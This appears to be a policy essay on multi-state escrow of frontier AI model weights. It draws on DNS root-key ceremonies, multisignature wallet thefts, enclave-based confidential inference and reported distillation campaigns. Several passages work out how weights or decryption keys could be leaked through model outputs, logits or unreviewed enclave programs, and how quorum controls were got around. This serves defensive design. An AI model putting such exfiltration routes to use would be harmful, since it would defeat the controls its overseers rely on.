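The switch to the new root key took place at 14:00 UTC on 11 October 2026. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, reports ICANN's announcement four days later that the replacement had been completed as planned. ICANN had received reports of problems on some systems and was assessing whether the switch was connected to them.

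Many resolvers automatically start to trust a new key after it has appeared in the root zone, signed by the current key, for 30 days. Three crypto officers therefore have to cooperate before those resolvers accept a successor. By July 2026, ICANN's data showed that more than 95 percent of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the new key. The first replacement was due in 2017, but ICANN postponed it for a year because many operators had not updated their systems. The people who rely on the root key thus have some influence over when its guardians can replace it, whereas people who rely on an escrowed model would have none over a re-keying, because only the holders use the key.

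Staff must keep a superseded key for 30 days, then destroy it at the next ceremony at each site. They destroyed the first KSK at ceremonies in May and August 2019, so deletion took three months from start to finish. The delay leaves time to discover that something still depends on the old key, but if an escrow group were re-keying after a theft, it would also give the thief three more months to collect shares.

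### Who can change the rules

A committee of PTI and ICANN representatives, not the outsiders who operate the KSK, writes the rules for it. The committee can make urgent security amendments that take effect as soon as it publishes them, and it decides whether an amendment is important enough to require public notice. Although editing the rules can't make a device accept two cards instead of three, it can change what the three officers' approval covers.

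It did so during the Covid-19 pandemic, when people could attend ceremonies only remotely. On 7 April 2020 the committee amended the key management policy to cover extra signatures in a disaster. At a ceremony sixteen days later, PTI used one set of approvals to sign keys for the next three quarters instead of one. PTI kept the later signatures itself until they came within the usual 180-day limit. The change kept the DNS running and required consent from both PTI and Verisign, as well as approval from their executives.

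An escrow agreement would need similar flexibility. Its members should decide in advance which rules an emergency can relax and who can declare one. If five holders could declare an emergency, and five could then approve a release, the effective release threshold would be five. An emergency power to extend existing access for a few weeks is less dangerous, as long as a holder can't use it repeatedly to avoid a vote.

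PTI can also replace the KSK in an emergency, which matters more for the comparison. If it suspects somebody has stolen the key, a security team draws up a plan, the committee and PTI's executives approve it, and PTI can publish an interim key within 48 hours. If it loses the key instead, it generates a new one and gives operators at least 30 days to install it, after which resolvers without the new key stop working.

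### Why weights need a higher threshold for copying

Replacing a stolen signing key repairs most of the damage. The thief can then use the old key only against resolvers that still trust it. The operators can accept a quorum as low as three of seven for using the KSK because they can detect misuse and respond within days. They have to generate a new key but lose nothing else of value.

Re-keying can't repair a theft of weights, because the thief's copy still works. A three-of-seven quorum is a reasonable model for short grants of inference access, which expire like signatures, but it would be a poor one for any action that lets someone copy the weights, including maintenance of the machines that run them.

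Weights are much larger than a signing key, which makes unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. RAND put a frontier model's weights at terabytes. A storage site could use network connections so slow that sending the whole file would take at least several months, and inspectors from different member states could watch every disk that leaves the building. These measures protect the weights only at sites the group can inspect. If every member keeps its own encrypted copy as insurance against a cut-off, anyone who steals one needs only the decryption key.

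## Multisignature wallets: spending rules and two thefts through administrative actions

Stolen cryptocurrency is more like stolen weights than a stolen signing key is, because replacing keys doesn't recover the cryptocurrency or the weights. Organisations that hold a lot of cryptocurrency often use a *multisignature wallet*, which pays out only when a set number of separate keys have signed. Several of the largest thefts happened without anyone stealing a key or getting around the required number of signatures. At the exchanges Bybit and Drift, signers unknowingly approved a change in who or what controlled the funds, and the thieves then took them.

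### Rules for spending

Each signer in a multisignature wallet has a complete key and uses it to sign a specific transaction. The signers never combine their keys, unlike the holders in Shamir's method, who rebuild a single key. The computers that maintain the blockchain, the shared ledger of who owns what, record a payment only if it comes with enough valid signatures. This is a policy threshold, since a program enforces it, but on a large blockchain thousands of independently run computers run that program, so a thief gains little by breaking into a few of them. A blockchain couldn't protect weights in the same way, because it can block a payment but can't stop six holders from combining their shares of a decryption key.

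Because software counts the signatures, it can apply different rules to different payments. The simplest rule is a limit on the amount. Suppose two of nine signers can pay out up to 10 coins a day, and larger amounts require six. The limit has to apply to the day's total, because otherwise two signers could make any number of 10-coin payments. Even then, the limit only slows a theft. Two signers could empty a wallet of 1,000 coins in 100 days if nobody intervened.

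A wallet can also keep a list of approved recipients. Paying an address on the list might take two signatures, and adding an address might take six. For weights, the equivalent would be a list of enclaves that may receive the decryption key. Such a list helps only if the recipients don't pass on what they get.

A *time lock* is an enforced delay between approving an action and carrying it out. During the delay, the other signers can find out about the action and try to stop it. Bitcoin wallets also use time locks to keep a backup key from working until the network has added a certain number of blocks (batches of transactions added about every ten minutes).

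Backup keys of this kind can lower the threshold after a long period of inactivity. A wallet might need six of nine signatures but accept three if its coins haven't moved for a year. This protects the owners when signers die or lose their keys. An escrow group has a similar problem, since a six-of-nine key becomes useless once four shares are lost. But the lower threshold takes effect without a vote, so the owners have to make sure that this doesn't happen in normal times.

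### Liquid's emergency keys

The Liquid Network is a separate ledger for moving bitcoin faster than the main Bitcoin blockchain can. Users send bitcoin to a wallet run by a group of companies, the Liquid Federation, and receive an equal number of LBTC tokens, which they can later exchange back for bitcoin. Fifteen operators each keep one key in a hardware device, and a withdrawal requires 11 signatures. Blockstream's *How does the Liquid Federation's multisig work?* explains that the wallet would freeze only if at least five operators stopped working at the same time, which matches the blocking-number formula (15 − 11 + 1 = 5).

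Blockstream, the company that develops Liquid's technology, added a second way to spend the bitcoin so that losing five keys wouldn't freeze it forever. Every coin in the wallet carries a time lock, and once the lock expires, two of three emergency keys can spend the coin. Blockstream holds all three keys, offline and in different parts of the world. The lock lasts 4,032 blocks (about 28 days) for a new deposit and 2,016 blocks (about 14 days) for the change left over when a withdrawal uses only part of a coin. The operators' software restarts the lock on any coin that hasn't moved for seven days by sending the coin back to the federation's wallet. If the network stopped, the emergency keys could spend the oldest coins after seven days and all of them after 28.

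In June 2020 the emergency keys became usable while the network was running normally. In *Patching the Liquid Timelock Issue* (2020), Adam Back, who heads Blockstream, attributes this to different time-lock settings on the hardware devices and the operators' servers, which sometimes made the servers restart a lock shortly after it had expired instead of before. As a result, the lock on a single coin of 870 bitcoin lapsed for 40 minutes, when Liquid held a little over 2,000 bitcoin. James Prestwich, the blockchain developer who made the problem public, put the gap at about an hour, according to CoinDesk's *Blockstream's Liquid Network Sent $8M in BTC Unsafely, Says Bitcoin Developer*. The coin did not move from 11 June until 25 June, so it had probably reached the end of a 14-day lock.

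Nobody used the emergency keys. But for those minutes, although nobody had voted to allow it, two keys belonging to one company could have moved money that normally took 11 operators to move.

Blockstream already knew about the bug. It had postponed the repair partly because the amounts at risk were small, but Liquid's deposits then grew twentyfold in about six months. A full repair required someone to install new firmware on the devices in person, which the Covid-19 lockdowns made almost impossible. In early July, engineers instead changed the software on four servers so that the servers would try to restart each lock seven days before it expired. As a result, if the network went down, the emergency keys would start to work after seven days instead of the intended 14.

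The emergency rule takes effect unless the wallet software keeps moving the coins. Blockstream's *Response to AJ Towns' Blog Post about Liquid Consensus Changes* describes a later shutdown in which Liquid was producing no blocks, but the operators' wallet software kept moving the funds solely to prevent this.

For escrowed weights, an inactivity rule could also let a group large enough to block releases make one itself. Suppose that decrypting the weights requires approval from six of nine states, but any three can do it after a year in which the group has approved nothing. Four states could refuse every request for a year, and then three of them could release the weights, so the effective release threshold is four instead of six.

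A safer rule would let holders object. The group would notify all nine before opening the emergency route, and four objections would keep it closed. Opening it would therefore require at least six holders to agree or stay silent. An ordinary release also needs six, but under this rule holders who had lost their shares would count in favour. The notice period would have to be long, because a cyberattack could cut several governments off from the group and prevent them from objecting.

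Liquid's emergency keys cannot spend funds until a lock expires, because the Bitcoin network rejects any earlier payment made with them. Emergency shares of a decryption key would work as soon as the holders received them, so the escrow group would need devices to enforce the wait.

### What the owners of a Safe wallet can change

Safe is a widely used program for multisignature wallets on Ethereum and similar blockchains. In a Bitcoin wallet, the conditions for spending a coin are fixed when the coin arrives, so changing the signers means moving the money. A Safe wallet is an account whose rules its signers (called *owners*) can change while the money stays in place:

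| Change | What it allows afterwards | Equivalent for escrowed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Add, remove or replace owners | The new owners can approve payments | Re-keying to different holders, or admission |
| Lower the threshold | Fewer owners can approve payments | Re-keying with a lower threshold |
| Enable a module, an add-on program | The module can make payments without the owners' signatures | Letting a program decrypt or export the weights on its own |
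| Replace the wallet's code | The new code can apply any rules | Updating the program in the enclave |

By default, each of these changes takes as many signatures as a payment. This is a risk when a wallet relies on spending rules to stop the owners who approve payments from paying themselves the whole balance, because administrative changes avoid the usual rules. A daily limit doesn't stop an administrative change because the change moves no money, and a list of approved recipients doesn't stop it because it has no recipient. If two owners could spend 10 coins a day and also enable modules, they could enable one that paid out everything.

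A company might also use a module for something ordinary, such as letting an employee spend a small allowance without asking anyone else. The owners approve the module once, and after that the threshold for those payments is one. Their approval covers everything the module's code can ever do, so a mistake in that code, or a later update to it, could cost them the whole balance.

Each administrative change therefore needs at least as many signatures as the largest payment it makes possible, and at least as long a delay.

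### Bybit: a transfer that replaced the wallet's code

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost nearly $1.5 billion in February 2025 in what was then the largest cryptocurrency theft. *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (Garcia, 2026) attributes it to North Korea. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, announced on the day of the theft that the signers had thought they were approving a transfer from an offline Ethereum wallet to one the exchange used for daily business. Their screens showed the right address, but the message they signed changed the wallet's code. This gave the thieves control of the wallet, and they emptied it.

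The signatures were genuine and met the quorum. Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026) describes the theft as a failure of the approval process that involved no bug in the wallet's code.

A higher threshold only for changing the code might have helped. Believing they were approving a transfer, the signers would have supplied only as many signatures as a transfer needs. The wallet would have rejected the change, because the number it required would have depended on what the transaction did, not on what the screen showed. The thieves would have had to ask for extra signatures on an apparently routine transfer, which might have made someone suspicious. A higher threshold for every transaction would probably not have helped, because an additional signer using the same interface would have seen the same false information.

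This is a good argument for giving different actions different thresholds, even when the same people approve all of them. But the wallet has to distinguish between types of action. A Safe transaction can run an outside program with the wallet's powers, so its effect depends on what that program does. The easiest solution is to apply the threshold for code changes to every such transaction.

An enclave that holds weights would need a similar rule, so that running a program the group hasn't reviewed takes as many approvals as releasing the weights.

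### Drift: two approvals out of five

Drift was a large trading platform on the Solana blockchain. Its code held users' deposits and determined who could withdraw what. A five-member Security Council controlled the settings, such as which assets Drift accepted as collateral for loans, where it got its prices and how much users could withdraw. According to *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026), an analysis by the security company BlockSec, any two members could change these settings, and the changes took effect immediately.

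Two approvals gave an attacker administrative control of Drift Protocol on 1 April 2026. The attacker made Drift accept a worthless token as collateral at an inflated price, relaxed the withdrawal limits, and then withdrew real assets against it. TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026) reports a loss of about $285 million in roughly 12 minutes. Drift later put the loss at $295.7 million.

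The two approvals authorized a change of administrator, not a withdrawal. But the administrator could change the rules that protected the deposits, so two approvals were effectively enough to take them. The other three members couldn't block the change, because blocking an action in a two-of-five group takes four members. A threshold this low also lets two separate pairs approve opposite actions, and whichever pair acts first can remove the other.

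Drift believed that the attacker had obtained the approvals in advance, probably by deceiving the signers about what they were approving, as The Block's *Drift says $280M exploit tied to 'sophisticated' admin takeover* (2026) reported the next day. A signed Solana transaction normally expires within minutes if nobody submits it. The signers had instead used a feature that keeps a signed transaction valid indefinitely, which is useful when someone signs on an offline computer. It also let the attacker choose when to use the approvals. BlockSec's analysis gives the order of events:

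| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 March | The attacker apparently has approvals from two members |
| 27 March | The council changes a member, which makes the earlier approvals invalid |
| 30 March | The attacker apparently has two approvals from the new council |
| 1 April | The attacker uses them |

The change of council on 27 March should have ended the attack, but only delayed it by a few days. BlockSec points out that signers expect unusual administrative requests while a council is changing, so the change may even have helped the attacker. TRM Labs reports that the new council's settings removed the delay on administrative actions. If so, Drift gave up its best chance of stopping the transfer, five days before it happened.

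An escrow group would be similarly vulnerable during a re-keying, when officials from nine governments have to approve technical requests they rarely see. The group could refuse to process any release for a few weeks before and after each re-keying.

Approvals that never expire can be dangerous even if nobody has deceived the signers. Suppose a release needs approval from six of nine governments. Over several years, five approve it, each for its own reasons, but no request gets six approvals. If the five approvals remain valid, any one of the other four governments can complete the release alone, even though some of the five may have changed their minds or lost an election. Someone can then save an old approval for a convenient moment, as with the secretly signed extension of old chip rules.

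The group could prevent this by counting only approvals that arrive within a fixed period, such as 14 days. Each approval should name the exact action and the current set of holders, so that any change of holders cancels it. Holders should also be able to withdraw an approval until the action takes place. BlockSec recommends higher thresholds and approvals that expire or that signers can revoke wherever signing and execution happen at different times.

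By early October, Drift's users could exchange their claims for slightly more than one cent per dollar lost, and about $9.2 million of the stolen money was frozen, according to The Block's *Drift opens exploit recovery claims with initial payouts of just over 1%* (2026).

### Which losses more signatures would have prevented

A higher threshold helps most when signers make their mistakes independently. Suppose that a false request fools each signer with a probability of 20 percent. If each signer checks the request in a different way, one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. If they all rely on the same screen, either everyone is fooled or nobody is:

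| Threshold | Chance of success if signers check separately | Chance of success if all rely on one screen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 26% | 20% |
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 20% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 20% |
| 6 of 9 | 0.3% | 20% |

A higher threshold would have been more likely to prevent the theft at Drift than the one at Bybit. The Drift attacker needed to deceive only two council members. With a threshold of four, the attacker would have had to deceive four members both before and after the council changed. The attack might still have succeeded, since whatever persuaded two members could have persuaded others. At Bybit, all the signers received the false information through the same interface, so a higher threshold would have helped little unless some of them had checked the transaction by other means.

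In Liquid's 2020 lapse, nobody deceived the signers. The emergency keys had become a second way to spend the money, so raising the main threshold from 11 of 15 to 13 of 15 would have made no difference. Requiring all three emergency keys would have made misuse only slightly harder, because one company held them all.

Liquid lost much more in September 2026, even though the 11-of-15 rule was in force and every key was safe. An attacker withdrew about 4,000 bitcoin, worth roughly $320 million. *liquid hack* (Narula, 2026) explains that Liquid conceals transaction amounts, so its software relies on cryptographic proofs that nobody has created money from nothing. The software saved the results of earlier checks to avoid repeating them, and a bug in that shortcut let the attacker create about 4,000 LBTC with no bitcoin behind them. The attacker then exchanged these tokens for real bitcoin. The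 operators' systems signed the withdrawal because they confirmed that the attacker had given up the tokens and that the bitcoin was going to an approved recipient.

The approved recipient was SideSwap, a service that withdraws bitcoin for users who aren't on Liquid's list. It forwarded nearly all of Liquid's bitcoin to the attacker, and later admitted that it should have checked the size, speed and origin of withdrawals. In practice, the list of approved recipients included anyone who used SideSwap. An escrow group that approved one company to receive weights would have the same problem if that company could pass them to its customers.

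Narula argues that even 100,000 operators would have made no meaningful difference, because they would all have accepted the same false tokens. The Bitcoin developer Michael Folkson, quoted in Gizmodo's *Hackers Drain $320 Million From Bitcoin's Liquid Network*, goes further and calls the arrangement "effectively single sig", since whoever writes the code that decides which withdrawals are valid can move the money. But Narula notes that some computers on the network were apparently running older software without the bug, and they got a different result from the rest when checking whether the transaction was valid. Signers running different software might therefore have helped.

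The attacker returned about 3,400 bitcoin the next day and kept 600. Blockstream refused to pay a 10 percent reward for the rest and covered the shortfall itself, restoring Liquid's full reserves by 3 November, according to The Block's *Liquid Network restores full bitcoin backing following $320 million exploit* (2026).

Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026, roughly four times as much as Bybit. Binance uses a system that checks each withdrawal request against the company's policies and then signs it. Crypto Valley Journal reports that TRM Labs concluded the attackers had made this system sign for them, though Binance has not yet published a full explanation. If TRM Labs is right, the thieves didn't need the keys, because they controlled the program that decided when to use them. An enclave that rebuilds a decryption key before counting approvals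 has the same weakness.

### Time locks in an emergency

A time lock can stop an action even after enough signers have mistakenly approved it to meet the threshold. At Drift, the attacker emptied the platform within minutes of taking control. Even a one-day delay would have given the other members a chance to notice that someone was about to replace the administrator. BlockSec and TRM Labs both recommend delays on administrative actions, and Drift has promised to add them, along with alerts for suspicious proposals before they take effect. Narula similarly argues for slowing down withdrawals.

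The delay only works if somebody is watching and has the power to stop the action. In a six-of-nine group, once six holders have approved a release, the other three can't block it, but they can contact the six and explain what the request really does. If the group counts the approvals again at the end of the delay, a single withdrawal is enough to stop the release. This lets a misled holder correct its mistake without giving the minority an additional veto. The delay also gives opponents of a release time to put pressure on the weakest of the six, so a group that expects this may prefer a short delay.

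For weights, the whole delay has to come before anyone can read them. An exchange might still freeze a payment that arrives too early, but the two-week delay is useless once someone has received a plaintext copy. The delay also doesn't slow down six holders who rebuild the key outside the enclave.

But a delay also slows down repairs. When Liquid's flaw came to light in September 2026, Blockstream updated some of the affected computers within a day, and a corrected version of the software came out three days after the theft. Under a 14-day time lock on updates, Liquid would have had to stay closed for two weeks or run with a known flaw. A public delay can also show attackers what the group is about to fix. Liquid's 2020 lapse had a similar cause. For security, Blockstream had made new firmware installable only with physical access to each device, and this restriction kept a known bug in place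 for months.

A delay can also protect an intruder. The day after the theft, Drift said it had already removed the compromised wallet from its council. If membership changes had been locked for two weeks, that wallet could have kept approving transactions in the meantime. An escrow group would face the same danger if it learned that a thief held five shares of a six-of-nine key but had to wait before issuing new shares.

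These problems mostly disappear if the delay applies only to actions that give someone new power over the weights. Pausing access can take effect immediately, as can a refresh that keeps the same holders and threshold. Releasing the weights, lowering a threshold, adding a holder or installing a program that can export the weights would have to wait.

Removing a holder is harder to classify because it takes power from one state and gives more to the others. The group could suspend the holder at once and leave the threshold at six. A release would then need approval from six of the remaining eight holders, so the suspension wouldn't make a release easier. It would make blocking and destruction easier, since three holders could prevent decryption instead of four. The suspension should therefore end after a couple of weeks unless the group confirms it.

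Software updates are the hardest case, because a security fix and a malicious change can look alike. A group could pause the enclave as soon as it discovered a flaw, then install the fix after a shorter delay, during which several states tested it separately. Users would lose access in the meantime. If the model ran hospitals or defences, the group might keep an older, reviewed version of the program ready so it could switch back without waiting.

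An emergency release without a delay is much harder to justify. A state that has suddenly lost access to a model needs to use it, and the group can grant inference access the same day. The state rarely needs a plaintext copy that quickly.

Finally, any reduction in the delay should take effect only after the old delay has passed. If the holders could set it to zero immediately, anyone who obtained their approval for that change could follow it with a release a minute later. Under this rule, an attacker who wanted to remove a 14-day delay would have to wait 14 days, and all nine holders could see the request during that time.

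## Inference access: when running the model approaches releasing it

Inference access should have a lower quorum threshold than release only if nobody can use that access to copy the model. Someone might copy it by changing the program that handles the decrypted weights, or by collecting enough of the model's answers to train another model to behave the same way.

### How a request reaches the model

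Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a reference design for running a model on a machine whose owner can't read the weights. (Pattern Labs is an AI security company.) With escrowed weights, a request would go through these steps:

1. A host computer starts a program inside a secure enclave and copies the encrypted weights into it.
2. The processor measures the program and signs an attestation, which includes a public key that the enclave has just generated.
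3. A key service checks that the attestation matches an approved program. It then encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key, so that only that enclave can read it.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chips, ideally over an encrypted connection to chips with protected memory of their own.
5. The user checks the attestation, encrypts a question that only the enclave can read, and sends it.
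6. The model runs, and the enclave encrypts the answer and sends it back.

The first four steps happen when a server loads the model, and the last two happen for every question. Key holders therefore decide which program may load the weights, but they have no part in individual questions unless the program gives them one.

Nine states could run the third step in two ways. They could entrust the whole key to one service and require six signatures to change its rules. Or each state could run its own service, which would hold one share of the key and send it to any enclave running a program on that state's list. The enclave would then rebuild the key from six shares. The second arrangement keeps the cryptographic threshold in force until the enclave combines the shares, and breaking into any one service would not reveal the key. However, six services have to be working whenever a server restarts.

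Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline for especially risky models and connecting it only when an enclave needs the key. They also describe generating the key inside an enclave. An escrow group could use such an enclave to split the key and distribute the shares, so that no state ever saw the whole key.

### Existing designs have one owner

*Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a working example of leasing a model to a customer that the owner doesn't trust, built by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and Mithril Security, a startup. The customer runs the model on its own machines but can't read the weights. The owner gets reliable usage figures and an off-switch that the customer can't remove. The demonstration ran on ordinary Intel processors, which are slow for AI, and its developers warned that it still needed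 fixes against some hardware attacks.

They suggested that the United States could lease its models to allies this way. That would protect the United States from its allies, but the allies would still depend on an off-switch in Washington, as Fable 5's users did in June 2026. An escrow group would have to replace the off-switch with a renewal quorum.

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside enclaves, published a standard called the Weight Custody Manifest. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) explains that a model's developer signs a list of conditions, and the weights stay encrypted until the customer's hardware proves that it meets them. The developer can withdraw access later if the conditions change. A key broker sends each enclave a single-use challenge, which stops anyone from replaying an old attestation. The broker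 checks the processor and, where the conditions require it, the AI chip.

OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers. The public version is a much weaker test because its 91 checks use synthetic evidence and skip the cryptographic verification of AI chips. Passing them shows only that the protocol's logic works.

The manifest could serve several states if six of them, rather than one builder, had to sign the conditions. The broker is harder to adapt because it would still hold the whole key, so whoever ran it could decrypt the weights. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* likewise has the model provider build the program, sign it and set the rules for releasing the key. None of these designs needs to protect the weights from the party that made them, but an escrow group may want that protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also limit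 their design to inference, so it would not cover a backup made during training.

### Approving a program can amount to release

Any program that runs a model has the decrypted weights in its memory and could send them out. An attestation proves which program is running, but not whether it is safe. The main safeguard for the weights is therefore the list of programs that may receive the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who can edit the key service's policy can technically decrypt the model. In their example, an attacker takes over an administrator's cloud account, finds the encrypted weights and the key that protects them, and gains access to both with a simple edit to the policy.

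If five of the nine holders could add a program to the list, they could add one that exports the weights, so approving a program has to take at least as many votes as releasing the weights. This requirement is met automatically when each state checks attestations itself, because an enclave running a program that only five states have approved receives only five shares.

A malicious program could export the key instead of the weights, since the key is only 256 bits long and would fit in a 16-token answer. Any member that kept an encrypted copy of the model as insurance could then decrypt it. The group can reduce this danger by encrypting the copy at each data centre under a separate key, so that a key stolen from one site opens only that site's file. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one key.

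The states also have to know what they are approving. An official may find nothing wrong in a program's source code, but the compiled version that runs in the enclave may contain something extra. If the host compiles it, the others have to trust the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's first remedy is a *reproducible build*, which always produces an identical file from the same source. Each state compiles the program itself and approves it only if the result matches the others. OPAQUE says two independent builds of its software matched across all 5,948 files. Outside components, such as code libraries, need the same scrutiny.

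A high threshold for new programs may be less of a burden than it sounds. The program only loads a model and runs it, so one version can serve many models and might rarely need to change. Security fixes are the main exception.

When the group replaces a program because of a security flaw, it also needs to take the old version off the list. Otherwise an attacker can start the old version, exploit the flaw and obtain the key. Removing a version gives nobody new power over the weights, so it can take fewer votes than adding one. If each state keeps its own list, any four can remove a version by deleting it from theirs, because the other five can't supply the six shares needed. But if that was the only approved version, those four have also stopped the model from loading anywhere. Removal doesn't immediately affect servers already running the old version, which keep the key until they restart.

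Connell, Fang and colleagues describe how the messaging app Signal updates the enclaves that hold its users' recovery keys in *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*. The old version of the enclave program never passes data to the new one, and each user's app decides whether to store its secret with the new version. An escrow group could adopt the same rule. A running enclave then could not hand the key to its replacement, and six states would have to send their shares again.

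Signal also splits each secret among three types of enclave, made by different manufacturers and run in different companies' clouds, so an attacker has to break all three. An escrow group could store its shares that way. This approach would help less with inference, because the machines that run the model need all the decrypted weights together, and a flaw in the one type of enclave they use would be enough to expose them.

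Physical attacks on enclaves have succeeded, so a state that hosts the machines may be able to extract the weights without anyone else's approval. Attestation can't rule this out, because an attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key can forge attestations with valid signatures. The group should therefore treat hosting the model and sending it questions as different actions. Hosting should take as many approvals as release, but sending questions to machines in another country can take fewer, since the user never touches the hardware.

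### Copying a model through its answers

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it as a cheap way to transfer skills from a large "teacher" model to a smaller "student" with little loss of performance. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Companies can also distil a competitor's model by asking it a very large number of questions.

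In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese developers of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told US senators that Alibaba had run a larger campaign, which Kundu, in *Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities*, dates to between 22 April and 5 June. A later count appears in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The two Alibaba figures overlap, so they can't be added together:

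| Company | Period | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported in February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |

The questions focused on the skills that set Claude apart, such as coding and using software tools. DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which makes good training material. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Closing accounts had limited effect because resellers replaced them, and one network ran more than 20,000 at once. Alibaba's traffic later peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering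 misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, found only one case of misuse involving the company's Fable or Mythos models, a case of distillation.

These are one company's accusations against its competitors. Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, account data and similar evidence that outsiders can't check, and it has long lobbied for the export controls that it argues distillation undermines. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and the Chinese embassy called similar White House claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. US agencies back the general charge. MeriTalk reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI named six Chinese companies in an advisory on 8 September and put their total at billions of tokens across millions of interactions since late 2024.

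Nobody in these accounts measured how much the student models learned. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Those models could score well on the tests that developers publish and do worse elsewhere. The best evidence that distillation works is indirect. Several companies apparently kept paying for it, in growing volumes.

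The answers are cheap to generate. Billions of tokens across millions of interactions suggests an average of about a thousand tokens each, so MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would come to about 13 billion tokens. At RAND's estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, generating them would cost under $65,000, compared with the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. The full cost would be higher, because customers pay more than the running cost, long coding sessions use far more than a thousand tokens, and the student model still has to be trained. But even a hundred times $65,000 would be less than a tenth of GPT-4's reported training cost.

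The student learns to imitate the teacher's answers to the kinds of questions the student's developer asked. It doesn't acquire the teacher's weights, and it may be much worse at anything the questions didn't cover. The developer also needs a model to start from and, as Anthropic points out, many advanced chips to do this at scale. The teacher's safeguards probably don't carry over.

The missing safeguards are the worst part for an escrow group. A member that distils the model gets a weaker version that it controls completely, and the group can neither withdraw nor update that version. The effective threshold for creating the distilled version is the one the group set for inference access.

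### Limits that keep access cheaper than release

A limit on how much each member can use the model slows both distillation and theft of the weights through the answers. Suppose that the model has a trillion parameters, stored in one byte each, which makes a file of one terabyte. (Pattern Labs and Anthropic put today's largest models at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters.) The model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 131,072, or 2 to the power of 17, so a token can carry at most 17 bits, or just over two bytes. A member with an allowance of ten million tokens a day can therefore receive at most 21 megabytes a day:

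10,000,000 tokens × 17 bits ÷ 8 = 21.25 million bytes

At that rate a terabyte takes about 47,000 days. The same allowance gives 10,000 answers of a thousand tokens each per day, which is enough to compare it with the campaigns that Anthropic reported:

| What the member collects | One member | All nine pooling their allowances |
|---|---|---|
| The full weights, hidden in answers | 129 years | 14 years |
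| As many answers as Alibaba from May to July (151 million) | 41 years | 4.6 years |
| As many as MiniMax (13 million) | 3.6 years | 144 days |
| As many as Moonshot (3.4 million) | 340 days | 38 days |
| As many as DeepSeek (150,000) | 15 days | Less than 2 days |

The times for extracting the weights are minimums, because text that must pass for an ordinary answer can hide far fewer than 17 bits per token, though a thief who accepted a compressed copy at half a byte per parameter would need half as long. With no limit, extraction would be much faster. At Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, a terabyte would take about five months.

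The table shows that a limit high enough for ordinary government use protects the weights well but stops only the largest distillation campaigns. One member could match Moonshot's campaign in under a year. The limit is easier to enforce than Anthropic's because the group can count each member's total tokens, so a member gains nothing by opening thousands of accounts.

A hidden flaw might make the enclave's program ignore the limit, so the group can't rely on that program alone to count tokens and should also make the outgoing connection slow. Nine members using their full allowances would receive 90 million tokens a day. If the enclave sends each token as a 17-bit number, that takes a line of about 18 kilobits per second, slower than a 1990s dial-up modem. A slow line offers no protection from the host, which has the machines and the encrypted file in its building. It also can't stop a program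 from leaking a 16-token key, which is another reason to use a separate key for each site.

The limit should count bits as well as tokens. Many models can return *logits*, the scores for every possible next token, instead of just the selected token. With 131,072 scores of two bytes each, the logits for one token take up 262,144 bytes. The logits for ten million tokens total 2.6 terabytes, so a malicious program could send out the full weights in about nine hours without exceeding the member's daily allowance. Logits also give an honest program's users much more information for training a student model. *Frontier Model Extraction/Distillation* (2026), a draft internet standard, proposes stricter release rules for weights and logits than for ordinary answers, in addition to quotas.

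Logging helps less here than it does for a commercial service. Anthropic detects distillation by looking for large numbers of similar questions about the same narrow skill, but a government won't want other governments reading its questions about its hospitals or defence. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls for logs of each attestation and key release that leave out users' questions, the answers and the weights. Such a log would show how often servers loaded the model. To catch distillation, the group could run a detector inside the enclave that reports only how repetitive a member's questions are. The detector would be part of the approved program, so changing it would take the same vote as any other program change.

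Each time a licence comes up for renewal, the group can review those reports. If a member's use suggests distillation, the others can lower its allowance or refuse to renew its licence, but the member keeps every answer it has already collected.

*Fine-tuning*, or further training on new data, should not come with ordinary access. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports a warning from Microsoft and NVIDIA that fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections while leaving its skills intact. A member that could fine-tune the model inside the enclave might therefore obtain an unrestricted version without ever seeing the weights. The group could still switch that version off, which it can't do after a release, so fine-tuning falls between ordinary access and release. A reasonable rule would let a member propose training data, have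 the group test the result, and require nearly as many votes to run the new version as to release the model.

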